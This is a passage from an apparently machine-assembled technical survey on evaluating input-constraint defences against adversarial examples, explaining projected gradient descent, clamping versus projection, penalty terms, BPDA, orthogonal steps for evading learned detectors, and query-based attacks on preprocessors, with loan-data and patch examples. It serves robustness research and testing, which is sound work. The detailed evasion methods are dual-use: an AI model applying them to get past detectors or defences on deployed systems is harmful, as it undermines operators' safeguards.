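# Adaptive attacks on defences that constrain inputs: why clamping and non-adaptive tests can overstate robustness

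## Defences that restrict inputs, and what a test of them can show

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Image classifiers, object detectors and the models that lenders and network operators run on tables of data are all vulnerable to such inputs. Input-constraint defences check each input against stated rules about what natural inputs look like, and reject or alter any that break the rules before they reach the model. Researchers test these defences by attacking them, so a test that uses a weak attack will overstate how robust a weak defence is.

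### Adversarial examples and patches

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it, and on every network they studied, the search succeeded with changes that a person could hardly see. In one batch, the network labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". Random noise was much less effective than the search. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but about half of the classifications were still correct. Changes of about 0.06 found by the search left none correct.

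Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that a classifier labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and shifted its pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The classifier then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. They attribute this to many tiny changes adding up. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. An attacker who shifts every value by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a shift of 0.007 moves the sum by more than a thousand times the average size of a weight.

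An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image that an attacker may alter freely, so the change need not be small. The attacker can also print the patch and place it in a real scene. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a table with a banana on it, which a classifier labelled "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed patch on the table, the same classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had optimised the patch over many photographs, at random positions, sizes and angles, so that it would work in new scenes. A picture of a real toaster, pasted into images in the same way, worked less well.

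### Projected gradient descent, clamping and projection

The standard way to search for adversarial inputs is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, build their work on it. Each step of the attack is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

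Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct label, and $x^t$ the attacker's version after $t$ steps. The loss $L$ measures how far the model, with parameters $\theta$, is from the correct answer. Its gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel makes the model more wrong. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel moves by the same small amount $\alpha$. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes that the attacker may make. If a step leads outside it, $\Pi$ returns the input to the nearest allowed point, and the next step starts from there. The "descent" in the attack's name refers to the loss with its sign reversed, since the attack increases the loss itself. For the panda, $\mathcal{S}$ would contain every change of at most 0.007 per value. For a patch, it contains every change confined to the patch's outline.

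The operation $\Pi$ is a projection: it moves a point to the nearest point that satisfies all the constraints together. Clamping instead resets each value that breaks a rule to the nearest allowed value, without regard to the others. When every rule concerns a single value, as with a limit on how far each pixel may move, clamping and projection give the same result. The results can differ when a rule links several values. For example, suppose two features must each lie between 0 and 1 and sum to at most 1, and a step of the attack moves them to (1, 1). The nearest permitted point is (0.5, 0.5), about 0.71 away. A clamp that corrects only the first feature gives (0, 1), at a distance of 1.

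Mądry and colleagues also asked how close PGD comes to the worst allowed input. For each of five images they restarted it from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that nobody can be certain an attack has found the most damaging input. Their networks had no rule-checking stage in front of them, and the allowed changes formed a simple box around each image, so these results give little assurance about a model that sits behind a colour rule.

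### The rules as a function

A general description of input-constraint defences comes from Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022), in *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing*. Let $c$ be a function that equals zero exactly when an input obeys the rules. A defence can use $c$ as a gate and refuse any input $z$ for which $c(z)$ is not zero. Or it can repair the input, replacing $z$ with the nearest one that obeys the rules:

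$$f(z) = \arg\min_{z'} \; v(z' - z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(z') = 0,$$

where $v$ measures the size of the change. "Nearest" means nearest among all inputs that obey the rules, which need not be a picture from the training data. An input that already complies passes through untouched, so an ideal repair costs nothing on ordinary images.

Ideally, $c$ would be zero for all natural inputs and no others. Feng and colleagues think this is far in the future. Existing defences instead rely on properties that natural inputs have and known attacks tend to lack, but an input can have all of these properties and still fool the model.

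Some restrictions are simple. Colour reduction rounds each pixel to a few levels, and at one bit per pixel, a grey image becomes black and white. JPEG compression discards much of an image's fine detail, and its advocates hope this also removes the attacker's changes. Both methods map every image into a smaller set of permitted ones. Feng and colleagues use more specific rules. One limits saturation by blacking out pixels in regions that are both vividly coloured and crowded with different hues, because adversarial patches often look like that.

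With tables of data, the rules usually come from the domain and the defender need not invent them. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, work with loan applications in which the instalment $I$, the amount $L$, the interest rate $R$ and the term $T$ must satisfy

$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}.$$

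A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. An attacker who changes the amount to 12,000 must also change the instalment to 398.57, or the lender's software can reject the application without running the model. The same data set has nine other relations between fields, 94 limits on field values and 19 fields that the attacker cannot change.

Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, write such rules as inequalities, $g_j(x) \le b_j$. Adding up the amounts by which an input overshoots them gives a usable $c$:

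$$c(x) = \sum_j \max\left(0,\; g_j(x) - b_j\right).$$

Nishad and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the altered record satisfies every inequality and the model misclassifies it. A feasible input here is one that satisfies the defence's rules and stays within the limits set on the attacker.

A test that ignores the rules for valid records can understate a model's robustness by counting infeasible records as successful attacks. It can also overstate robustness by discarding those records as failures without looking for feasible ones. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on models for tabular data, reports that tests that ignore the rules overstate robustness and lead to poorer choices of models and defences.

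### Adaptive and non-adaptive attacks

What a test shows depends on what the attacker is allowed to know. A threat model specifies the attacker's knowledge, goals and permitted changes. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one there may be no experiment that could contradict the claim that the defence works.

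A non-adaptive attack does not use knowledge of the defence being tested. For example, a tester might run PGD with its usual settings against the undefended model, then feed the results to the defended one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defender has completely specified the defence. The attacker uses knowledge of how the defence works and is limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive, and the attacker can construct a new one.

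Work on colour reduction illustrates the difference between non-adaptive and adaptive tests. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, compare a model's prediction on an image with its prediction on a "squeezed" copy, which has fewer colours or some smoothing, and reject the image if the predictions differ too much. They tried eleven attacks mounted without knowledge of the defence. Their combined detector caught 98% of the adversarial images on handwritten digits and 85% on two sets of photographs, with false alarms on around 5% of legitimate images. They added that robustness to adaptive attackers needed further study. In the same year He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked colour reduction by checking, during the search, whether the image still fooled the model after its colours were reduced. Against one-bit reduction of handwritten digits they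 succeeded on every image, though they needed larger changes (an average distance of 3.86 from the original, against 1.38 with no reduction). This shows that colour reduction by itself contributed little once the attacker accounted for it, but it does not overturn the 98% result, which was for the combined detector.

Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". Such an evaluation can show that a defence is broken, but passing it is weak evidence of robustness. Researchers developed and tuned the existing attacks against earlier defences, so those attacks may work badly on a new one.

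### Why a failed attack gives only an upper bound

Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to show that a defence can fail, while showing that it holds would require ruling out every attack the threat model allows. They examined nine defences from a single conference and got past seven, six of them completely, although the designers had argued that these withstood adaptive attacks.

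The same asymmetry appears in the numbers. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. Let $r(x')$ be 1 if the defended model handles the input $x'$ correctly and 0 if it does not, counting a rejected attack as correct handling. An attack $a$ turns each test input $x$ into one altered input $a(x)$. The worst case takes the minimum over every altered input that the threat model allows, and $a(x)$ is only one of those, so

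$$\operatorname*{mean}_x \; r(a(x)) \;\ge\; \operatorname*{mean}_x \; \min_{x' \text{ allowed}} r(x').$$

A test measures a model's accuracy under the attacks tried, which is an upper bound on its accuracy under the worst allowed attack. The defender wants to know this worst-case accuracy, but for most models nobody can compute it exactly. A stronger attack can lower the bound, but never below the true value. Testers also need to measure accuracy on clean inputs, because a defence that rejected every input would have a perfect robustness score but be useless.

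If a model keeps 80% accuracy under PGD, either 80% of the inputs have no adversarial version within the limits, or many of them do and PGD failed to find it. Such failures can easily happen with colour reduction. Suppose the defence rounds every brightness to 0 or 1. Changing a pixel from 0.30 to 0.31 then makes no difference after rounding. The gradient through the rounding step is zero, so PGD, which relies only on the gradient, does not change the input, even though moving a pixel from 0.49 to 0.51 would flip it from black to white. Researchers use the term gradient masking when a defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial inputs.

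Running several different attacks helps, provided the tester combines the results properly. Take three test inputs and two attacks, A and B, with these outcomes for the model:

| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Stronger attack on this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 2 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | right | right | right |
| Robust accuracy | 67% | 67% | 33% |

A tester who averages each attack separately and reports the lower figure will report 67%. But an attacker who knows the model can try both attacks on every input and keep whichever works, and only input 3 withstands both. In symbols,

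$$\operatorname*{mean}_x \; \min_a \; r(a(x)) \;\le\; \min_a \; \operatorname*{mean}_x \; r(a(x)).$$

Both sides are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, and the left side is at least as tight. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting the left side, as do Carlini and colleagues, who observe that the gap is often small in practice. Carlini and colleagues add that scoring each input against its strongest attack avoids comparisons in which one defence does better against attack X and another does better against attack Y.

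Many studies of patches attack object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around the things in an image. Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps a true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common threshold is 0.5. As the tester accepts less confident predictions, the detector finds more of the true objects, but usually a larger share of its boxes is wrong. Average precision summarises this trade-off for each class of object as the area under the curve of precision against the share of objects found, and mAP is the mean over classes. A patch can lower mAP by hiding real objects or by making the detector draw boxes where there is nothing.

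The upper-bound argument holds for mAP too. Feng and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks in a driving simulator, which left the defended detector at 38.00% and 43.33%, and the lower figure limits any claim for the defence. Scoring each image against its strongest attack takes more care, because mAP ranks boxes from all the images together, so there is no per-image mAP to minimise. A tester can instead pick the most damaging version of each image by another measure, such as the detector's loss, and then compute mAP once over the chosen images. The result is still a valid upper bound, but it may not be lower than the score under the strongest single attack.

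## How to model an attacker who knows the constraints

An attacker who knows that a defence checks its inputs faces a harder problem than the one ordinary PGD solves, because the altered input must both mislead the model and pass the check. The difficulty depends on what the defence does with inputs that break its rules and on how much the attacker knows about those rules.

### The attacker's problem

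Let $z$ be the attacker's version of an input $x$ with correct label $y$, and let $L(z, y)$ be the undefended model's loss on $z$. If the defence refuses every input that breaks the rules, the attacker has to solve

$$\max_{z} \; L(z, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, z) \le \varepsilon, \quad c(z) = 0.$$

Here $d$ measures the size of the change, $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget, and $c(z) = 0$ means that $z$ obeys the rules. For a patch, the patch's outline takes the place of the budget. If the defence instead repairs inputs with a function $f$, the problem becomes

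$$\max_{z} \; L(f(z), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, z) \le \varepsilon.$$

The rules no longer appear as a constraint. The attacker may break them freely, as long as the repaired input still misleads the model.

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, call this way of stating an attack the max-loss form. In the alternative, the min-radius form, the attacker looks for the smallest $d(x, z)$ at which the model goes wrong. This gives a distance for every input, whereas the max-loss form shows only whether the model withstood the attack at one preset budget. The max-loss form became popular partly because a plain budget is easy to enforce. A rule-checking defence removes that advantage, as Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*.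 The attacker now has to fool the model and pass the check, both of which are hard to enforce as constraints, and can move only one of them into the objective.

The loss is a proxy for attack success. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls for a consistent loss, meaning that a higher value always corresponds to a stronger attack. The model's own loss is not consistent when the defence rejects inputs. An image in garish colours may have a very high loss and still fail because the defence rejects it before it reaches the model.

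The budget applies to the input that the attacker submits, not to what the model receives after preprocessing. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) studies a network that reads sensor signals after a preprocessing stage has normalised and padded them. By default, standard attack toolkits would alter the normalised signal and limit the change there, but a real disturbance occurs before preprocessing. The paper's attack therefore searches over raw signals and computes gradients through the preprocessing.

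### Rejecting and repairing

With the same rules and the same budget, a defence that repairs inputs leaves the attacker at least as many options as one that rejects them. Since $f(z) = z$ whenever $c(z) = 0$, anything that gets past the gate works just as well against the repair:

$$\max_{d(x,z)\le\varepsilon,\; c(z)=0} L(z, y) \;\le\; \max_{d(x,z)\le\varepsilon} L(f(z), y).$$

The additional options are inputs that break the rules and become harmful when the defence repairs them. Suppose that $x$ obeys the rules and the attacker submits an input $z$ at distance $\varepsilon$ from it. An ideal repair moves $z$ to the nearest compliant input, which is at most $\varepsilon$ away because $x$ is compliant. The model may therefore receive an input as far as $2\varepsilon$ from $x$, twice as far as the attacker could have moved it directly.

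Practical repairs do not always pick the nearest compliant input, and this can help the attacker. The saturation rule of Feng and colleagues blacks out the offending pixels, so an attacker who can colour an object vividly enough might get the defence to erase it. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a rule for scoring such cases in models that turn camera images and written commands into robot movements. The attacker must submit a prompt that keeps the meaning of the original command. If a text preprocessor turns that prompt into a different command, and the robot then does what the attacker wanted, the paper counts this as a failure of the defence.

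Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a gate robust up to distance $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a repair robust up to $\varepsilon/2$. Suppose a gate accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every other input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. An attacker submits some $z$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$. If the gate accepts $z$, the label is correct. If the gate rejects $z$, the repair replaces it with the nearest input that the gate accepts. Since the gate accepts $x$, this replacement is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$, and therefore within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, where every accepted input is labelled correctly.

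When the gate is a neural network, nobody has an efficient way to find the nearest accepted input, so the theorem rarely gives a usable repair. Tramèr uses it instead to judge whether a claim is plausible. A claim that a detector has 90% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 implies that there is a classifier, however slow, with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the implied classifier would have been far better than any known at the time.

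Both versions of the attacker's problem treat a rejection as a win for the defender, which is wrong when the attacker gains from rejections, for instance by making a vehicle discard its camera input. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) penalises the defender for rejections and lets the attacker cause either a misclassification or a penalised rejection, whichever does more damage. The penalty is highest for rejecting a clean input and never increases as the change to the input grows. *GateDrain* (2026) studies attackers who aim only to trip a gate. In its setting, a small model answers the inputs it is confident about and passes the rest to a server, and the attacker tries to make it pass on nearly everything. A threat model for an input-constraint defence should therefore specify who is harmed when an input is rejected.

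### What the attacker knows

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows fully how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. The threshold of a colour rule is a poor secret because the defender cannot move it far without damaging ordinary photographs. It is also easy to extract. An attacker who can see whether the system accepts an image can find a saturation limit on a 256-level scale in about eight queries by repeatedly halving the range.

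Tests with less knowledgeable attackers still have some use if the conclusion matches the attacker's level of knowledge. An attacker who knows nothing about the defence can mount only a non-adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, expect any defence to pass this test, and passing supports only the claim that existing attacks, used unchanged, do not get through. *MissClick* (2026) studies attacks that make a model click in the wrong place on a screen. It reports that JPEG compression and blurring cut the attack's success rate on one model from 75% to below 21%, but adds that this does not establish robustness to an attack optimised through the preprocessing. The difference can be large. In the *GateDrain* experiments, all twelve preprocessing settings failed against adaptive attacks, which got the small model to pass on at least 99.8% of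 inputs.

An attacker who knows the rules only in outline may know that the defence restricts vivid, crowded colours, but not where the limits lie. The attacker can avoid any plausible limit by using no colour at all. If the check is a trained detector, the attacker can train a substitute in the same way on similar data, attack that, and hope that the result transfers. A failed attack at this level supports a claim about attackers who cannot get the details. That claim no longer applies once the details leak, and it may fail sooner. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examined Magika, a model that reads only selected bytes of a file. Changing which bytes the model reads, without the attacker's knowledge, made attacks transfer much less often, but nearly all of them succeeded once the attacker made larger changes than those used in training.

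An attacker who knows the exact thresholds can compute $c$ for any input without sending a query. Only the model's loss is uncertain, and the attacker can estimate it with a substitute model. If the attack fails, that supports the claim that the rules leave little room for attacks that transfer between models. This test is realistic where the rules are public and the model is not, as in lending, where anybody can look up the formula for an instalment.

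A failed attack supports a claim about the worst case only if the attacker had full access to the code and gradients (white-box access). Carlini and Wagner reason that if an attacker with full access fails, an attacker with less must fail too. This is true of the best possible attackers but not of particular attacks, because gradient masking can stop PGD with full access to the model while an attack that only sends queries succeeds. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also counts computing effort as part of an attacker's capability, so a test that ran for a hundred steps supports a weaker claim than one that ran for ten thousand.

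An attacker limited to queries submits inputs and sees labels, or sometimes scores. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) writes the loss that an attacker with scores observes behind a preprocessor $f$ as $L(f(z), y)$, which is the objective for attacking a repair. The attacker therefore pursues the right goal without knowing that $f$ exists, but wastes queries on neighbouring inputs that yield no information because they lead to the same repaired input. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) found that a standard attack needed changes about seven times as large once the system resized or compressed images before classifying them. The paper's remedy was to identify the preprocessor first, often with only a few hundred queries, and then attack with that knowledge. An attacker limited to queries can therefore soon learn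 the constraints, and testing a defence with a query attack that ignores the preprocessor gives little evidence of its robustness to one that accounts for it.

Carlini and Wagner first test an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, because if that attack succeeds, the other tests are unnecessary. They then test an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. They test one with partial knowledge only if the first attack failed and the second succeeded, because otherwise the earlier results already show whether it would succeed.

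### Clamping, projection and penalty terms

The simplest adaptation of PGD keeps its gradient step and adds an operation that makes the input satisfy the constraints again. If that operation is an exact projection, every intermediate input is feasible and the attack needs no extra settings. But formulas for exact projections exist only for simple sets. Liang and colleagues point out that even when an ordinary distance limit is combined with pixel bounds, the usual practice of applying one and then the other may find a feasible point that is not the nearest. For most other measures of distance, there is no formula.

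*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) approximates a projection by alternating a few PGD steps with a few steps of a diffusion model, a network that gradually turns noise into realistic data, and adjusting each diffusion step towards satisfying the constraints. Clamping takes less computation, but it can cancel much of a step's progress, and when several clamps are applied in sequence, a later one may violate a constraint that an earlier one restored. Clamping also interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from step to step because, as Carlini and Wagner note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, it changes the position on which the optimiser bases its next step.

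A penalty term lets the attack leave the permitted set and makes it pay for doing so:

$$\max_{z} \; L(z, y) - \lambda\, c(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, z) \le \varepsilon.$$

The gradient then contains information about the rules as well as about the model, so the attack can trade one against the other at each step. Feng and colleagues suggest that loss terms of this kind might work better than the clamping in their own attack. Simonetto and colleagues give a recipe for building $c$ from written rules:

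| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a \le b$ | $\max(0,\, a - b)$ |
| $a = b$ | $\lvert a - b \rvert$ |
| $a$ is one of $b_1, \dots, b_k$ | smallest of the $\lvert a - b_i \rvert$ |
| Rule 1 and rule 2 | sum of their penalties |
| Rule 1 or rule 2 | smaller of their penalties |

For the loan from the previous section, raising the amount to 12,000 without changing the instalment gives a penalty of 66.43, while a classifier's loss is often around 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty would be so much larger than the loss that the attack would do little except restore the old loan. With a very small $\lambda$, the penalty would be too weak to enforce the formula. Rescaling the features helps, but $\lambda$ still needs tuning.

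The same difficulty arises in the min-radius form, where the weight balances the size of the change against misclassification. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest weight that still produces a successful attack usually works best. To find it they ran 20 rounds of binary search for each image, with 10,000 gradient steps in each round. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, report that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude between inputs and between models, so one fixed value will be wrong for many of them. They adjust it during the attack. For a rule $g_j(z) \le b_j$, a standard version of this method updates the weight $\mu_j$ after each step by

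$$\mu_j \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \mu_j + \rho\,(g_j(z) - b_j)\right),$$

where $\rho$ sets how fast the weight responds. The weight rises while the input breaks the rule and falls once there is room to spare. Rony and colleagues average successive weights, because otherwise they spike and destabilise the search. Nishad and colleagues give each rule on a data table its own weight, which also allows a tester to treat some rules as stricter than others.

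Penalties do not guarantee a feasible result. The final input may still break a rule slightly, and a strict gate will reject it, so the tester has to check $c$ exactly at the end. Leaving all of the repair until then is risky, however. Simonetto and colleagues ran PGD without the rules, then used a mathematical solver to look for a compliant record near its output. Either the solver found none within the budget, or the record it found no longer fooled the classifier. Liang and colleagues prefer a general-purpose constrained solver that handles the rules as explicit constraints throughout. It reports how far the final point violates them and how close it is to a point that no small move would improve, so a tester can tell whether the attack converged or ran out of steps.

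### Changing the variables

An attacker can avoid enforcing a rule by searching only among inputs that satisfy it. The idea is to write $z = h(w)$ for some differentiable function $h$ with $c(h(w)) = 0$ for every $w$, and then to optimise $w$ without any constraint. For pixel values between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner use

$$z_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w_i) + 1\right).$$

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, $z_i$ always lies between 0 and 1. The value $w_i = 0$ gives mid-grey, and $w_i = 2$ gives 0.98. The substitution works with any optimiser, including those with momentum. Its weakness is that the curve flattens near the limits. At 0.98, a given small change in $w_i$ moves the pixel about 14 times less than at mid-grey. A pure black or white pixel would need an infinite $w_i$, so any such pixels in the starting image need a slight adjustment.

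The same approach handles rules that link several features. In the loan example, the attacker can choose the amount, rate and term freely and compute the instalment from them. The gradient with respect to the amount then includes its effect on the instalment, which rises by about 0.033 for each unit added to the amount at that rate and term. This gradient is more informative than the one in the modified PGD of Simonetto and colleagues. Their method uses a repair operator to recompute features after each gradient update, so the gradient does not account for the recomputation.

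When nobody can write a formula for $h$, the attacker can use a generative network instead. The network turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic image, and the attacker searches over codes instead of pixels. Athalye and colleagues use a change of variables against defences that pull each input back to a set of realistic ones. They look for an $h$ whose outputs the defence leaves unchanged, $f(h(w)) = h(w)$, so that they can leave $f$ out of the gradient calculation. The attack cannot find harmful inputs that the network cannot generate, and staying within a small budget around a particular image may be hard. A failed attack may therefore reflect the generator's limits rather than the defence's strength.

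### Learned detectors and orthogonal steps

Some defences use a second network to score how unnatural an input $z$ looks, and reject it when the score $s(z)$ is above zero. Attacking only the classifier is a weaker test than attacking both networks, as *ATRO* (2020) notes about models trained with an option to reject. The obvious way to attack both is to maximise $L(z, y) - \lambda\, s(z)$, where $L$ is the classifier's loss. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that this attack may push the score far below zero while the classifier still labels the input correctly. They call this perturbation waste, because the attack uses some of its perturbation budget on a goal it has already met. A value of $\lambda$ that works well at the start of the search may also work badly at the end.

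Their first remedy, selective gradient descent, works on one goal at a time. At each step, the attack tries to mislead the classifier if the classifier is still right, and otherwise tries to lower the detector's score. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) give a variant in which each term stays active until the attack meets that term's goal. In both versions, a step towards one goal can undo progress on the other, which is common when the two gradients conflict.

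Orthogonal steps deal with that conflict. Let $a = \nabla L$ be the direction that most increases the classifier's loss and $b = \nabla s$ the direction that most increases the detector's score. Before stepping along $a$, the attacker removes the part that lies along $b$:

$$a_\perp = a - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}\, b.$$

If $a = (1, 1)$ and $b = (1, 0)$, then $a_\perp = (0, 1)$. A step along $a_\perp$ still raises the loss and, to a first approximation, does not change the detector's score. On steps that target the detector, the attacker removes the part of $b$ along $a$ and steps against what remains.

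This method needs no weight, but it leaves no direction to step in if $a$ and $b$ point in the same or opposite directions. Long steps still change the score, because the gradient describes it only near the current input. PGD keeps only the sign of each component, which can also make the step no longer orthogonal to $b$. For example, with $b = (1, 2)$, the direction $(-2, 1)$ is orthogonal, but its signs give $(-1, 1)$, which raises the score. The method also needs a graded score. A yes-or-no rule has no useful $b$, so the attacker has to construct a graded score, for example from the distance to the threshold.

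Another option is to merge the two networks. Carlini and Wagner treat "adversarial" as an extra class, next to the $N$ ordinary ones. If $Z_i(z)$ are the classifier's raw class scores, the extra class gets the score

$$Z_{N+1}(z) = (s(z) + 1)\, \max_i Z_i(z).$$

If the top score is positive, the extra class has the highest score exactly when the detector rejects the input. A standard attack aimed at any other wrong class then fools both networks at once. The formula was chosen because it keeps the scores on a similar scale, so that a single trade-off weight can work throughout. Tramèr and colleagues also recommend feature matching, which means picking a natural image of another class and altering $x$ until the model's internal response to it resembles the response to that image. A detector that inspects those responses then finds little to flag.

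### Repairs without usable gradients

Rounding, blacking out and snapping to the nearest permitted colour all have gradients that are zero or undefined. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), due to Athalye and colleagues, runs the real repair when computing the model's output and replaces it with a smooth stand-in $g$ when computing the gradient. If the repair changes inputs only slightly, the identity function will do as the stand-in, which gives

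$$\nabla_z L(f(z), y) \approx \nabla_u L(u, y)\Big|_{u = f(z)}.$$

One-bit colour reduction turns a pixel at 0.30 black. BPDA calculates whether the model's loss would rise if the black pixel became brighter. If it would, BPDA brightens the raw pixel by, for example, 0.01. After 21 such steps, the pixel reaches 0.51 and flips to white, provided that the budget allows a change of 0.21.

BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, so it often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. Athalye and colleagues found that also using the stand-in to compute the model's output made the attack much weaker or useless. If a defence transforms its inputs at random, the attacker also averages gradients over many random transformations (expectation over transformation).

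The identity is a poor approximation of a rule that blacks out suspicious regions. Its gradient shows how the loss would change if the black pixels had other values, but contains no information about the saturation limit that caused the blackout. An attacker could follow this gradient for a long time without escaping the rule, and would do better to add a penalty for approaching the limit. A gate that rejects inputs outright produces no repaired input for BPDA to use, so the attacker needs a penalty or another way of satisfying $c$.

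Sometimes the attacker can go around the repair. Sitawarin and colleagues first attack the model directly and obtain a harmful input $z^*$ of the kind that the preprocessor puts out. They then look for the cheapest raw input that leads to it:

$$\min_{z} \; \lVert z - x \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(z) = z^*.$$

Resizing, where $f(z) = Mz$ for a known matrix $M$, has an exact solution. The full method assumes that processing an input twice gives the same result as processing it once, and that the outputs vary continuously. Rounding breaks the second assumption, but it shows why an attacker should search for an input that needs a smaller change. To make the model receive a white pixel where the original value is 0.30, the attacker could submit 1, a change of 0.70, or 0.51, a change of 0.21. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) requires an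 adversarial object to pass through preprocessing unchanged. That condition is safe, but it is stricter than a repairing defence requires, and here it would force the attacker to make the larger change.

### Search without gradients, and restriction by hand

Evolutionary search needs neither a differentiable model nor differentiable rules. Simonetto and colleagues start from many copies of the original record, which already obeys the rules, then combine and mutate them over many generations. They score each candidate on the model's output, the distance from the original, and the total violation of the rules. A candidate survives if no other beats it on all three scores, so the attacker doesn't have to weight the goals against each other. The search requires many model evaluations. Random mutations will almost always break rules that are exact equations, so the attacker may have to recompute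 the dependent features.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced a search method for attackers who see only the model's final decision. The search starts from an input that already fools the model, usually one very different from $x$, and moves towards $x$ while still fooling the model. If the starting point also satisfies the constraints, the attacker can discard any move that breaks them, but when the permitted set is narrow, this means discarding most moves. Tramèr and colleagues advise trying gradient-free methods even when gradients are available, because some losses don't readily give useful gradients.

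An attacker can also restrict the search by hand to a family of inputs that will pass. Against a rule on saturated colours, a greyscale patch is the natural choice. Grey has no saturation, so the patch passes at any threshold, and the attacker needs to know the rule only in outline. This is effectively a change of variables that replaces three colour values per pixel with one brightness value, and PGD can search the family without hitting the colour limit. Feng and colleagues tested a patch of this kind devised by an outside evaluation team.

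An attack restricted to one family of patches can miss stronger attacks outside it. For example, the rule may permit many muted colours that would do more damage than grey, but a greyscale attack will never find them. If that attack fails, the tester learns only about grey patches. The family also has to satisfy the other rules, because a grey patch full of fine detail can still exceed a limit on high frequencies.

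### Matching the technique to the constraint

A constraint is disconnected if the permitted inputs form separate regions. Suppose a lender offers loan terms of only 36 or 60 months. The penalty for a term of $T$ months is the smaller of $\lvert T - 36 \rvert$ and $\lvert T - 60 \rvert$, which peaks at 48 between the two permitted terms. An attack that starts at 36 months has to cross that peak to reach 60, and a gradient step on the penalty will usually push it back. Running a separate attack from each permitted term and keeping the best result avoids the problem.

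Discrete constraints, such as whole-number brightness levels, are an extreme case because they permit only isolated points, and there are far too many to try them all. Carlini and Wagner ignore the restriction during the search and round afterwards. If rounding spoils the attack, they change one pixel value at a time among the permitted levels until it works again. This repair never failed in their experiments.

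Most real defences combine several kinds of constraint, and an attack can combine techniques too. For example, it can use a tanh substitution to keep pixels within their bounds and a penalty to discourage violations of a rule on frequencies.

| Constraint | Example | Techniques to try first | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Each pixel between 0 and 1 | Clamping, which is an exact projection here; tanh substitution | Clamping disturbs momentum; tanh slows near the limits |
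| Coupled | Instalment fixed by amount, rate and term | Computing one feature from the others; penalties with a weight for each rule | The final input narrowly breaks a rule |
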